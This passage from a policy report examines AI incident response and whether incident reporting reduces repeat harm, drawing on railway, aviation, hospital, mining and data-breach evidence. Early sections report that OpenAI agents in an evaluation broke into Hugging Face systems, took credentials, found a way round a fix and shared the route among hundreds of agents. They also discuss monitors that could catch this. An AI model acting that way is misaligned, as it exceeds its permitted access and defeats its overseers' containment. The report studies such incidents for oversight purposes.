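OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. One noted removal concerned how the main model was trained and used, which is a system factor. CrowdStrike, a security company, advised on OpenAI's own investigation, but the public still has to rely largely on OpenAI for the part of the explanation that most concerns its choices as a developer.

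### Choosing a correction

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's planned corrections under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Companies usually need several corrections, because quick ones tend to fix only part of the problem. The correction speeds below are rough estimates.

| Correction | Speed | Who it protects | Main weakness |
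|---|---|---|---|
| Changed permissions, such as requiring a nurse to confirm each chest-pain ranking or cutting an agent's internet access | Minutes to days | The organisation that makes the change, or all customers if the provider makes it for them | The system becomes less useful, so staff may be tempted to undo it |
| A filter that catches dangerous requests, answers or actions | Hours to weeks | Everyone using the provider's hosted service | It misses cases that its designers did not foresee |
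| Retraining | Weeks to months | Everyone who receives the new version | The fault may only become rarer, and new faults may appear |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to days for a hosted system | All the provider's customers, who also lose the service | Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model |

None of these protects people who use another company's model, even if it has the same weakness, but a correction to a shared component can. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in its software service, which the agents had exploited, and a patch from JFrog would protect every company that installed it. No common supplier can correct a flaw in a model's training, so the other developers have to learn about it and correct their own models.

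In the triage case, the hospitals' stopgap is to send every chest-pain patient to a nurse. The provider could build this rule into the chatbot as a filter and keep it there while engineers retrain the model. Withdrawing the chatbot makes sense if the hospitals don't have enough nurses for this, or if the investigation suggests that the chatbot misjudges other emergencies too.

### Telling those affected and sharing the lesson

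Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore spent several days responding without OpenAI's logs, which could have shown where the agents had gone and which credentials they had taken.

The federal practices ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel would help a victim that suspects a particular developer, but not one that doesn't know whose agents are in its systems. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The voluntary status of the practices supports that complaint, because it means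 they give an affected company no right to a prompt warning, a list of what the agents accessed or help with repairs.

Reporting an incident to an authority does not ensure that other developers learn from it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal reporting to government from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A useful lesson from the break-in would fit in a few lines: developers should look for impossible tasks before launching thousands of agents, check whether the agents can communicate through shared services, and run monitors on internal tests. OpenAI published enough for others to draw this lesson. If it had sent its account only to a confidential government office, another developer might have repeated the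 evaluation with the same faults.

### Should an independent board investigate?

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. Plaintiffs cannot use the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) notes that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents, so its method relies on experts to infer the likely ones from public accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more about their own incidents, but they still largely decide what to investigate and what to release.

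In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The board could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses, but it would not assign legal fault. With those powers, it could have pursued the questions about training and safeguards that METR's agreement excluded. In November, members of both parties made a second proposal, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

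Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as weaknesses in the AI supply chain. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify as an attack affecting critical infrastructure or as a supply chain weakness. The triage failure would not qualify, because nobody hacked anything. Such a board would therefore leave most harm to patients and chatbot users to other investigators.

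One objection is cost. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI in six days. At that rate, twenty inquiries a year would cost $8 million in computing, before salaries. A government could afford that, but only if the board chooses its cases carefully. The board should also pay for its own computing, since an investigator who depends on a company's credits has a reason to avoid offending that company.

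Confidentiality is a harder problem because a board may need details of the model's training methods, the victim's security records and users' conversations to explain why the model behaved as it did. A leak could help competitors or attackers. That risk justifies secure handling and careful publication, but the company under investigation doesn't need to decide what the public may read, since the board could hear its objections and then make the final decision.

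A shortage of experts may be the most serious practical problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood, and should use established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to trace an intrusion, but fewer of their staff will have studied why a model pursues a goal its developer never gave it. The roles named in coverage of Markey's bill (engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts) are also better suited to tracing intrusions than to explaining model behaviour. A board would need both kinds of specialist, and would have to compete for them with the companies it investigates. It would also need AI to read the logs, preferably a model from a company with no part in the incident.

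Operators of European industrial sites that handle dangerous substances already investigate their own incidents. The *Common Inspection Criteria*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, help inspectors judge whether the operators' investigation programmes are adequate. An AI authority could save money by reviewing most company investigations in this way and keeping full independent inquiries, which GovAI also recommends, for the few incidents where the company's own conduct is the main question. Reviewers would need the power to demand missing evidence, because otherwise a company could pass by writing a thorough report about a narrow question.

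### Checking that the fix holds

OpenAI's repair in early July was real, but the agents found another way through almost at once. The federal practices therefore ask companies to verify containment before agents resume work, and, as Johnson reports, the agencies want executives to take part in decisions to restart, with the risks in front of them. A company could check a correction in five steps:

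1. Confirm that the change is live everywhere the system runs. A hospital still using an old version of the triage chatbot has not received the fix.
2. Replay the original case with and without the change, many times, because the output can vary. The UK AI Security Institute has replayed one of its own incidents.
3. Try new cases that played no part in designing the fix, such as older women who describe their pain as pressure or indigestion.
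4. Ask people who did not build the fix to get around it.
5. Count recurrences in real use, and repeat the tests after every update.

Fixes need to be tested on new cases because a fix can look better than it is on the incident that inspired it. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting this kind of behavior. The result is good evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of July's events, but weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds of misbehavior.

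Even a correction that makes a behavior much rarer can also leave many attempts when enough agents are running. Suppose 1 agent in 20 would try to compromise infrastructure, and a correction cuts that a hundredfold, to 1 in 2,000. An evaluation with 20,000 agents would still produce about ten attempts. In July, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others through the message board, so the remaining barriers would have to stop all ten.

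## Has incident reporting reduced repeat harm in other industries?

The best studies suggest that reporting and disclosure rules can reduce harm by anything from a few per cent to about 40 per cent, but some schemes had no effect that researchers could measure. The studies compare railways, mines, workplaces or US states that had such a rule with similar ones that did not, because nobody can observe the accidents that would have happened without the rule. This makes it harder to check whether a whole reporting system prevents repeat harm than whether a single correction holds, which a company can test by replaying an old case.

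Reporting could reduce harm in three ways:

- Organisations learn from reports and remove the cause. The provider of the triage chatbot corrects the way it ranks older women with chest pain.
- Publicity deters carelessness. A provider that expects bad press after an incident tests its chatbot more thoroughly before releasing it.
- A warning lets people protect themselves. The second hospital sends everyone with chest pain to a nurse, even though the chatbot still has the fault.

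These mechanisms call for different rules. Learning depends on candid reports, which people give more readily in confidence, while deterrence requires naming the company. A warning has to reach the people at risk quickly but need not explain the cause. Evidence that one mechanism works is therefore only weak evidence that a system built around another will work.

### What a rising number of reports means

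The number of reports is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to safety because it can rise whether errors become more or less common. Suppose a hospital has 100 medication errors in a year and staff report 20 of them. Managers then promise not to punish anyone who reports, and the next year there are 60 errors, of which staff report 30. Reports have risen by 50 per cent, although errors have fallen by 40 per cent. Reports would also have risen from 20 to 30 if errors had increased to 150 and staff had still reported only one in five.

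Real hospitals have the same problem. *Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System* found that staff at a Japanese hospital had filed no incident report for 25 per cent of the patient falls on record. It also cites research on acute hospitals in which the reported rate ranged from 0.2 to 11.5 falls per 1,000 bed days, mainly because some staff reported more of them than others. The hospitals therefore probably differed less in safety than in reported falls.

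A high number of reports can even be a good sign. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* compared English hospital trusts' reporting rates with staff survey results. Trusts that encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told staff what had changed received significantly more reports, while those that seemed to punish staff for reporting received fewer. Ranking trusts with fewer reports as safer would therefore have penalised the more open ones.

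Changes in the law or in exposure can also change the count. In the United States, the number of known data breaches rose after states required companies to disclose them, because previously secret breaches entered the statistics. Reports to the US railways' confidential system fell by 64 per cent between 2019 and 2020 (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System*). The pandemic had cut train services and staff, so there was less to report and fewer people to report it.

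Good studies avoid this problem by measuring events that are recorded even if nobody volunteers a report, such as derailments or violations that inspectors find. They also need a comparison group. Aviation, the famous case, lacks one because pilots at every US airline could use NASA's confidential reporting system. US deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the system has existed for most of that time. But engines also became more reliable, aircraft gained systems that warn of high ground and other aircraft, and airlines trained their crews in simulators. Incident reports may have prompted some of those improvements, which makes the effect of reporting even harder to separate.

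The size of the improvement also suggests that reporting was only part of the cause. In the railway studies, the largest fall in accidents that researchers could plausibly credit to reporting was 41 per cent. Reducing deaths 81-fold would take more than eight such falls in succession.

### Confidential reporting on four railways

The most direct test of learning from near misses comes from the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) set up and which is the railway counterpart of NASA's aviation scheme. As in aviation, a neutral body, usually NASA, removes names from the reports, and staff who report are not disciplined for many minor violations. A team of union representatives, managers and FRA inspectors then looks for causes and recommends corrections.

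*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four railway sites for five years each. It combined accident records with interviews and staff surveys, and compared results at two of the sites with those at places that did not use the scheme.

| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before and after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
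| 1 | Derailments from human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 to 2.87 (down 41%) | A site on the same railway without the scheme: 2.15 to 2.35, no significant change |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 to 0.56 (down 30%) | Months before the scheme or with little use of it |
| 3 | All derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 to 2.6 (down 20%, not significant) | The years before the scheme |
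| 4 | Derailments from human factors, per year | 3.8 to 2.2 (down 41%, not significant) | Areas without the scheme: 103 to 62 (down 39%) |

Derailments at Site 4 fell by the same percentage as at Site 1, but they fell almost as much in areas without the scheme, so something else was probably responsible. Without the comparison to those areas, the evaluators might have counted Site 4 as a success.

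Site 1 provides the strongest evidence because derailments fell there but stayed about the same at the comparison site. The period before the corrections covers three and a half years, so one bad winter is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Site 1 began with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate, which gave it more room to improve.

The result at Site 2 is less certain. The evaluators counted a month as high-use if staff filed at least one report about a damaged switch. The rates in the table imply only about 25 derailments in the high-use months and 43 in the others. The evaluators adjusted for snowfall, which was heavier during the scheme and would have made the railway look worse.

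The evaluators also chose a different outcome for each site, partly based on what staff said had improved. That is a sensible way to find an effect, but it makes a chance result more likely to be mistaken for a real effect. The FRA ran the scheme, paid for the evaluation and used the findings to recruit more railways, though the evaluators' candour about Site 4 is some reassurance.

#### How the reports helped

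At Site 2, the benefit seems to have come more from repairing hazards quickly than from understanding their causes. A train can damage a switch, the movable section where tracks divide, by running through it when it is set for the other track. Before the scheme, crews who did this sometimes tried to repair the switch themselves to avoid punishment, and a bad repair could derail the next train. Once the scheme protected them from discipline, they told a manager, who had the switch repaired at once. The review team also tried to stop crews from damaging switches, but it was not sure that its measures worked, because the damage continued.

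Site 1 recorded more minor incidents, most of them damaged switches, as its record-keeping improved. The number rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month, while the cost of accidents from human factors fell by 53 per cent per car moved. The fall in cost was not statistically significant, and the evaluators had excluded a month in which one derailment caused more than $2 million in damage. Still, the results are consistent with staff reporting small problems before they became expensive.

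Site 4 had the most reports, with more than three times as many per eligible employee as any other site, but many contained too little detail to be useful. Ranney and colleagues found that some staff seemed to file reports mainly to gain protection from discipline, after management introduced a more coercive disciplinary system. Union members also did not help carry out corrections. Four sites are too few to show which of these problems mattered most, but the case is a reason not to judge an AI reporting system by how many reports it receives.

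Site 3 also reported a 39 per cent fall in disciplinary hearings, which saved an estimated $890,000. This is weak evidence that work became safer, because the scheme excuses staff from discipline. Hearings could fall even if staff made as many mistakes as before.

#### What happened when the scheme grew

Later evidence is less encouraging. Multer and colleagues found that railways in the scheme sometimes had lower accident rates than railways outside it, but not consistently from year to year. They also could not separate the scheme's effects from those of other safety measures. Only one of the railways they studied, Metro-North in the New York area, formally tracked whether its corrections worked.

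They also classified 232 corrections that railways had made in response to reports. About 44 per cent were administrative, such as a new procedure, and 27 per cent were symbolic, such as a sign. Only 16 per cent changed equipment or engineering. Administrative corrections are often quicker, but many rely on people remembering them. In the triage case, the equivalent would be a memo asking staff to watch for chest pain in older women, rather than a software change that sends all such patients to a nurse.

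A safety lesson can fail to spread even within one company. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of a large freight railway, each with its own review team. One team found that outdated terminology was creating a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended a wider correction. Reports often had too little detail to analyse easily, and many employees doubted the promise of confidentiality. The researchers suggest that the trial's original length of 12 months was too short for staff to see that colleagues who reported came to no harm.

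### Airlines and hospitals learn unevenly

Airlines learn more from some near misses than from others. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines how US airlines' safety changed with experience. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

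Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They looked less closely at events that had not yet caused one, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

This study tests learning directly, but it cannot prove that an accident or near miss caused the improvement that followed. Accidents are so rare that an airline that has one this year will probably have none next year, whatever it changes. This is less of a problem for lessons from other airlines' accidents, because an accident at one airline does not make another airline's record unusually bad.

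The finding suggests that organisations use near misses mainly to confirm dangers they already recognise, which weakens the argument that near misses offer plenty of lessons with little harm. In the triage case, the hospital would probably investigate if the patient collapsed in the waiting room, but it might dismiss a wrong ranking that a nurse happened to correct.

Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* describes airline safety investigators who spend much of their time reviewing minor incidents and near misses rather than accidents. Many hospitals collect reports without comparable capacity to act on them. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3 per cent of processed reports came with written recommendations for preventing a recurrence. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary by researchers who had analysed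 more than 60,000 incident reports, argues that health services collect too much data and do too little with it. Part of its explanation is a cycle in which staff who see no result from their reports have less reason to file more.

The 3 per cent figure probably understates what hospitals do, because a ward can correct a simple problem without writing a recommendation. It also measures hospitals' actions rather than harm to patients. But a hospital that changes nothing after a report cannot have reduced harm by learning from it, so the figure is a reason to doubt that collecting reports is enough to reduce harm.

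### Publicity can deter, if the right people notice

Some of the strongest evidence that publicity improves safety comes from US workplaces. In 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about facilities that had broken safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, OSHA issued one when a fine was at least $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications.

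Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that threshold as a natural experiment. A facility fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If other workplaces improve more after fines just above the threshold, publicity is the likely reason. Johnson found that other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries after fines just above it. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. According to the American Economic Association's summary, other companies within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations.

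The design is strong because companies did not choose whether to receive publicity. Its main limitation is that it measures the effect of publicity for fines near $40,000, which might differ for much smaller or larger violations. Inspectors had also found these violations, so a company could not avoid publicity by keeping quiet, as an AI company often can when it finds an incident in its own logs. Publicising every voluntary report in this way might discourage reporting more than carelessness.

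Mines offer a closer comparison because US law has, since 2010, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to include their own safety records in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. The government already published the same records elsewhere, so the study could isolate the effect of presenting them to investors.

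According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, an earlier version of the study estimated that injuries fell by 13 per cent and safety citations per hour of inspection by about 11 per cent. Inspectors issue the citations, so owners could not have produced that fall simply by reporting fewer injuries. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the safety improvement came at the expense of output.

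The study's weakness is that registered owners differ from other owners. Congress created the requirement a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at a mine owned by a large listed company, and other listed companies may have come under pressure to improve regardless of the new rule. Even so, the study suggests that where information appears can matter as much as whether it is public. A database of AI incidents that no customer or investor reads might do little until someone puts its contents into contracts or financial reports.

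#### When customers do not punish the company

Home Depot does not seem to have lost many customers after a large data breach became public. In September 2014, a journalist revealed that criminals had been stealing payment card details from the US home improvement chain, and the company later put the total at 56 million cards. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined debit card sales at 302 of its stores over 20 weeks. It compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away. If customers had wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more where they could easily switch to Lowe's.

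The study found no such difference, and Hydari and colleagues question whether fear of breach disclosure leads companies to improve their security. But the sales estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that includes a loss of up to about 16 per cent at the stores near a competitor. The figures for customer visits are more informative, since they make a fall of more than about 5 per cent unlikely. The study also covers only one company over a few months. Hydari and colleagues cite research on another retailer whose customers spent less after a breach, though the effect faded over time.

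The results may differ because publicity works through particular audiences, and some have more reason to react than others. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly reactions from their workers, whose own safety was at stake. Home Depot's customers had less reason to leave, since banks usually refund fraudulent payments and Lowe's might suffer the next breach. A hospital that reads about a faulty triage chatbot has a much stronger reason to change supplier because its own patients are at risk, but a person using a free chatbot may react more like a Home Depot customer.

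### Do warnings help victims protect themselves?

US breach notification laws are the best-studied attempt to reduce harm by warning people. By the end of 2009, 45 states had passed one. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after they adopted a law with states that had not yet adopted one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average.

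An early version of the study, quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, found no statistically significant effect, and Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports an average reduction of 2 per cent in data up to 2007. A later version, with data to 2009, estimated a 5.7 per cent reduction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. An estimate that changes this much is a weak basis for predicting what an AI law would achieve, though the additional data may have revealed a real effect.

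Romanosky and colleagues also relied on complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission, and a new law might make people more likely to complain. They tried to correct for this by counting how often newspapers in each state mentioned identity theft. The complaints did not separate identity theft caused by breaches from theft caused by stolen wallets or anything else. The paper describes its estimate as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the percentage is a share of all reported identity theft. If breaches caused a third of the total, a 6 per cent overall fall would mean the laws prevented about 18 per cent of the thefts they were designed to prevent.

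The laws may have worked by warning victims or by frightening companies into better security, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Many victims did not act on warnings. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. After a breach at the data company ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

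A later paper, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, which counts against the idea that fear of disclosure improved security. But as with other incident counts, the number could stay flat if companies suffered fewer breaches and disclosed a larger share of them.

Kesari (2024) re-examined breach notification laws by their individual provisions, comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity theft rates had followed a similar path. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Public Citizen, the basic duty to disclose a breach had only small effects. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Laws that did not exclude low-risk breaches increased these reports by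 4 per cent.

If warnings to victims were the main benefit, the basic duty to disclose should have had a larger effect. A regulator may be more useful because it can press the company to improve, or recognise that several companies have the same weakness. The 4 per cent increase has at least two possible explanations. People who receive too many letters may ignore the important ones, or the letters may prompt them to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. If the second explanation is right, the laws look harmful only because the study, like Romanosky and colleagues', counted reported thefts.

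Both explanations support limiting AI warnings to faults the recipient can act on. A warning to hospitals about the triage chatbot would be easier to act on than most breach letters, because it would go to organisations with staff on duty rather than to thousands of individuals who must each act for themselves.

### What successful schemes share, and whether AI has it

The industries differ too much for anyone to calculate which features of a scheme matter most. But the conditions that helped on the railways are much the same as those researchers describe in other industries. Woodier and colleagues, who reviewed how several industries manage near misses, list usable reporting systems, a good safety culture, feedback, commitment and training. The table lists five more specific conditions drawn from the evidence and compares them with the state of AI in late 2026.

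| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| People believe that reporting is safe | English hospital trusts that seemed to punish reporters received fewer reports | Only partly. Companies can report to federal agencies voluntarily, but they face subpoenas and lawsuits over safety incidents |
| Reports contain enough detail | Site 4 had the most reports but often too little detail, and no measurable benefit | Often for the developer of a hosted system, which can keep full logs; seldom for a user or hospital |
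| Those who analyse reports can get problems fixed | At the three more successful railway sites, staff and managers worked together on corrections | Yes, if the developer investigates its own hosted model; no, if a hospital finds a fault in someone else's |
| Lessons reach others with the same problem | One freight terminal corrected a problem that others probably shared | Rarely. Some companies publish detailed accounts, but nothing makes them share lessons routinely |
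| Someone checks whether harm has fallen | Only one of the railways in the later evaluation formally tracked its corrections | Developers can count faults in their logs, but often cannot see the harm |

AI developers can correct problems faster than railways can. A railway has to repair each switch and train each crew, while a developer can change a hosted model for every customer in a day. One good report about a model could therefore prevent far more repeat harm than a report about one damaged switch. This advantage disappears if the report never reaches the developer, or if the same weakness exists in a competitor's model.

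Trust is probably the hardest condition to meet. Even Site 1, which had the clearest fall in derailments, later left the railway scheme. Ranney and colleagues found that the site did not believe a planned national database would protect its anonymity or that of its employees. Frontier AI developers have even more reason to fear being identified, because there are so few of them. The FRA's original trials also ran for five years at each site, partly to allow trust to develop. In that time, an AI company may replace its models and reorganise the teams that built them several times.

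The railway evidence suggests that a scheme for hospitals and other deployers could succeed sooner. Deployers' anonymity is easier to protect, and a nurse who reports a wrong ranking is much like a train driver who reports a damaged switch. The scheme would need someone at each hospital with the authority to change how staff use the chatbot, and a direct way to tell the provider about faults that only it can fix.

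Such a scheme could also produce better evidence than the railways did. The evaluators at Site 2 had to compare 25 derailments with 43, gathered over more than eight years. A chatbot used in hundreds of hospitals might produce as many wrong rankings in weeks. If hospitals joined the scheme in stages, in random order, researchers could compare those already receiving warnings with those still waiting to join. They would need to count missed heart attacks from patients' diagnoses, because the scheme would change how many wrong rankings staff reported. Urgent warnings would still have to go to every hospital at once, so the trial could test only the routine exchange of reports.

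## Has incident reporting reduced repeat harm from AI?

Nobody knows whether incident reporting has reduced repeat harm from AI, because no study appears to have measured it directly. Such a study would have to count harm from causes that earlier incidents had already revealed, and include a comparison group, as the better studies of railways and mines do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* refers to evidence that incident reporting can prevent costly incidents and recalls, but it is describing reporting systems in general. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and warns that such records cannot show how often agents fail or whether safeguards work.

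Indirect evidence suggests that some AI harms have become rarer per use. Better models probably explain much of the decline, and the available records don't show how much, if at all, reporting contributed.

### What the public databases count

Besides the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, researchers often use AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest counts for the database and the monitor. The AIAAIC figure is older and comes from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

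| Database | Entries | How it gets them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | People submit news articles and other documents, and editors review them |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | Software gathers clusters of news articles, and AI models classify them |
| AIAAIC | 905 incidents (May 2024) | Anyone can submit, and editors review |
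| MIT tracker | Same incidents as the AI Incident Database | Researchers relabel them by cause, type of risk and severity |

The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents in May 2024, more than double the number about two years earlier. The increase could reflect more harm, but it could also reflect wider use of AI, more press coverage or more effort by volunteers.

The OECD's total is larger partly because its software can count one event several times. It processes news in four-day windows, so an article published a week after the first reports may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, which fell to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

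Both databases also miss a great deal. Before an event reaches them, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell a journalist or another source that the database follows. A fatal crash involving a driverless car will usually reach the databases, but a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably will not. Coverage also depends on how much time volunteers have. In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), one prolific contributor describes stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones add nothing or when time runs out.

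Companies that test driverless cars in California must report every collision, so news-based incident counts can be checked against better data there. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly counts from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. McGregor, who founded the database, co-authored the paper.

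Specialised collections have similar problems. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, one security website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis. Excluding those records raises the share of events that caused real harm from 24 to 31 per cent, although the agents are no more dangerous. Companies also seldom publish attacks their safeguards stopped, so the registry contains little evidence of controls that worked.

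An analyst needs to know what caused an incident to identify a repeat. Two crashes may involve the same car and similar injuries, but if a faulty sensor caused one and a bad map caused the other, the second is not a repeat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough for broad classification. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) tries to automatically link new reports to earlier incidents, which the AI Incident Database's editors do by hand. This could save the editors time, but software that matches descriptions will find similar-sounding events whether or not they share a cause.

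### Separating harm from use

Suppose an AI system causes 40 repeat harms in 10 million uses one year and 60 in 30 million the next. The count has risen by 50 per cent, but the rate has halved, from 4 per million uses to 2. Both figures matter, because more harm occurred even though the average use was less likely to cause it. The rate may have fallen because the provider learned from the first year, or because the new users gave the system easier tasks.

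Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure (how much a system is used) separately, then classify the trend. They call it "mitigating" if use grows while harm per use falls, "escalating" if both grow, "concentrating" if use falls while harm per use grows, and "receding" if both fall. They do not classify the trend when the data are too poor to tell.

They tried this on conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, estimating 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by about two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The trend would therefore count as mitigating.

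These estimates are rough. The calculation applies OpenAI's published figures on its own users and models to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave quite differently. Given the uncertainty, the method assigned a probability of only 59 per cent to "mitigating" and 10 per cent to "escalating", with the rest unclassifiable. The improvement came from newer models that answered better. News stories and lawsuits about users' deaths may have pushed OpenAI to improve them, but the estimate can't show whether they did.

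Abraham and colleagues take a different approach, borrowed from public health. During an epidemic, officials have to act before they have reliable case counts, so they judge which phase the outbreak is in. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. no evidence that it has occurred
2. rare
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. persistent, without effective controls
5. persistent, but with controls that reduce it
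6. rare because controls work

A falling repeat-harm rate would appear as a move from the fourth phase to the fifth or sixth. However, software cannot assign the phases reliably from news-based data. For driverless cars, the phases it derived from the AI Incident Database matched those from California's mandatory reports in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. The paper therefore proposes that panels of experts assign the phases, using the incident data as one input.

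It also includes a rare attempt to test whether particular measures reduced AI incidents. The estimated risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) in August 2020, but not after broader measures such as the EU AI Act. The TikTok result is fragile, because the database recorded hardly any deepfake incidents in 2020. The paper also had no count of deepfakes, so it estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects. None of the measures it highlights was specifically a reporting rule, and it lists better-controlled studies of interventions as future work.

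### Invented citations in court filings

In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became famous. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, recalls hoping at the time that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and calls that hope naive. The hope was reasonable, since a lawyer can avoid the mistake by looking up each case before citing it.

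The best record of what followed is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. Charlotin says it generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It held 116 cases in late May 2025. By the end of December it held about 712, roughly 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it held 2,334.

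Publicity did not stop repeat incidents, though there might have been more without it. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem also persisted despite court orders on AI use, ethics opinions and training courses. Part of the reason may be that these warnings mostly went to lawyers. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves, who are unlikely to read professional guidance. But more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers.

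Cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings now seem to be falling. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Use of AI in legal work has probably grown meanwhile. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If the fall is real, the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably dropped even faster than the count.

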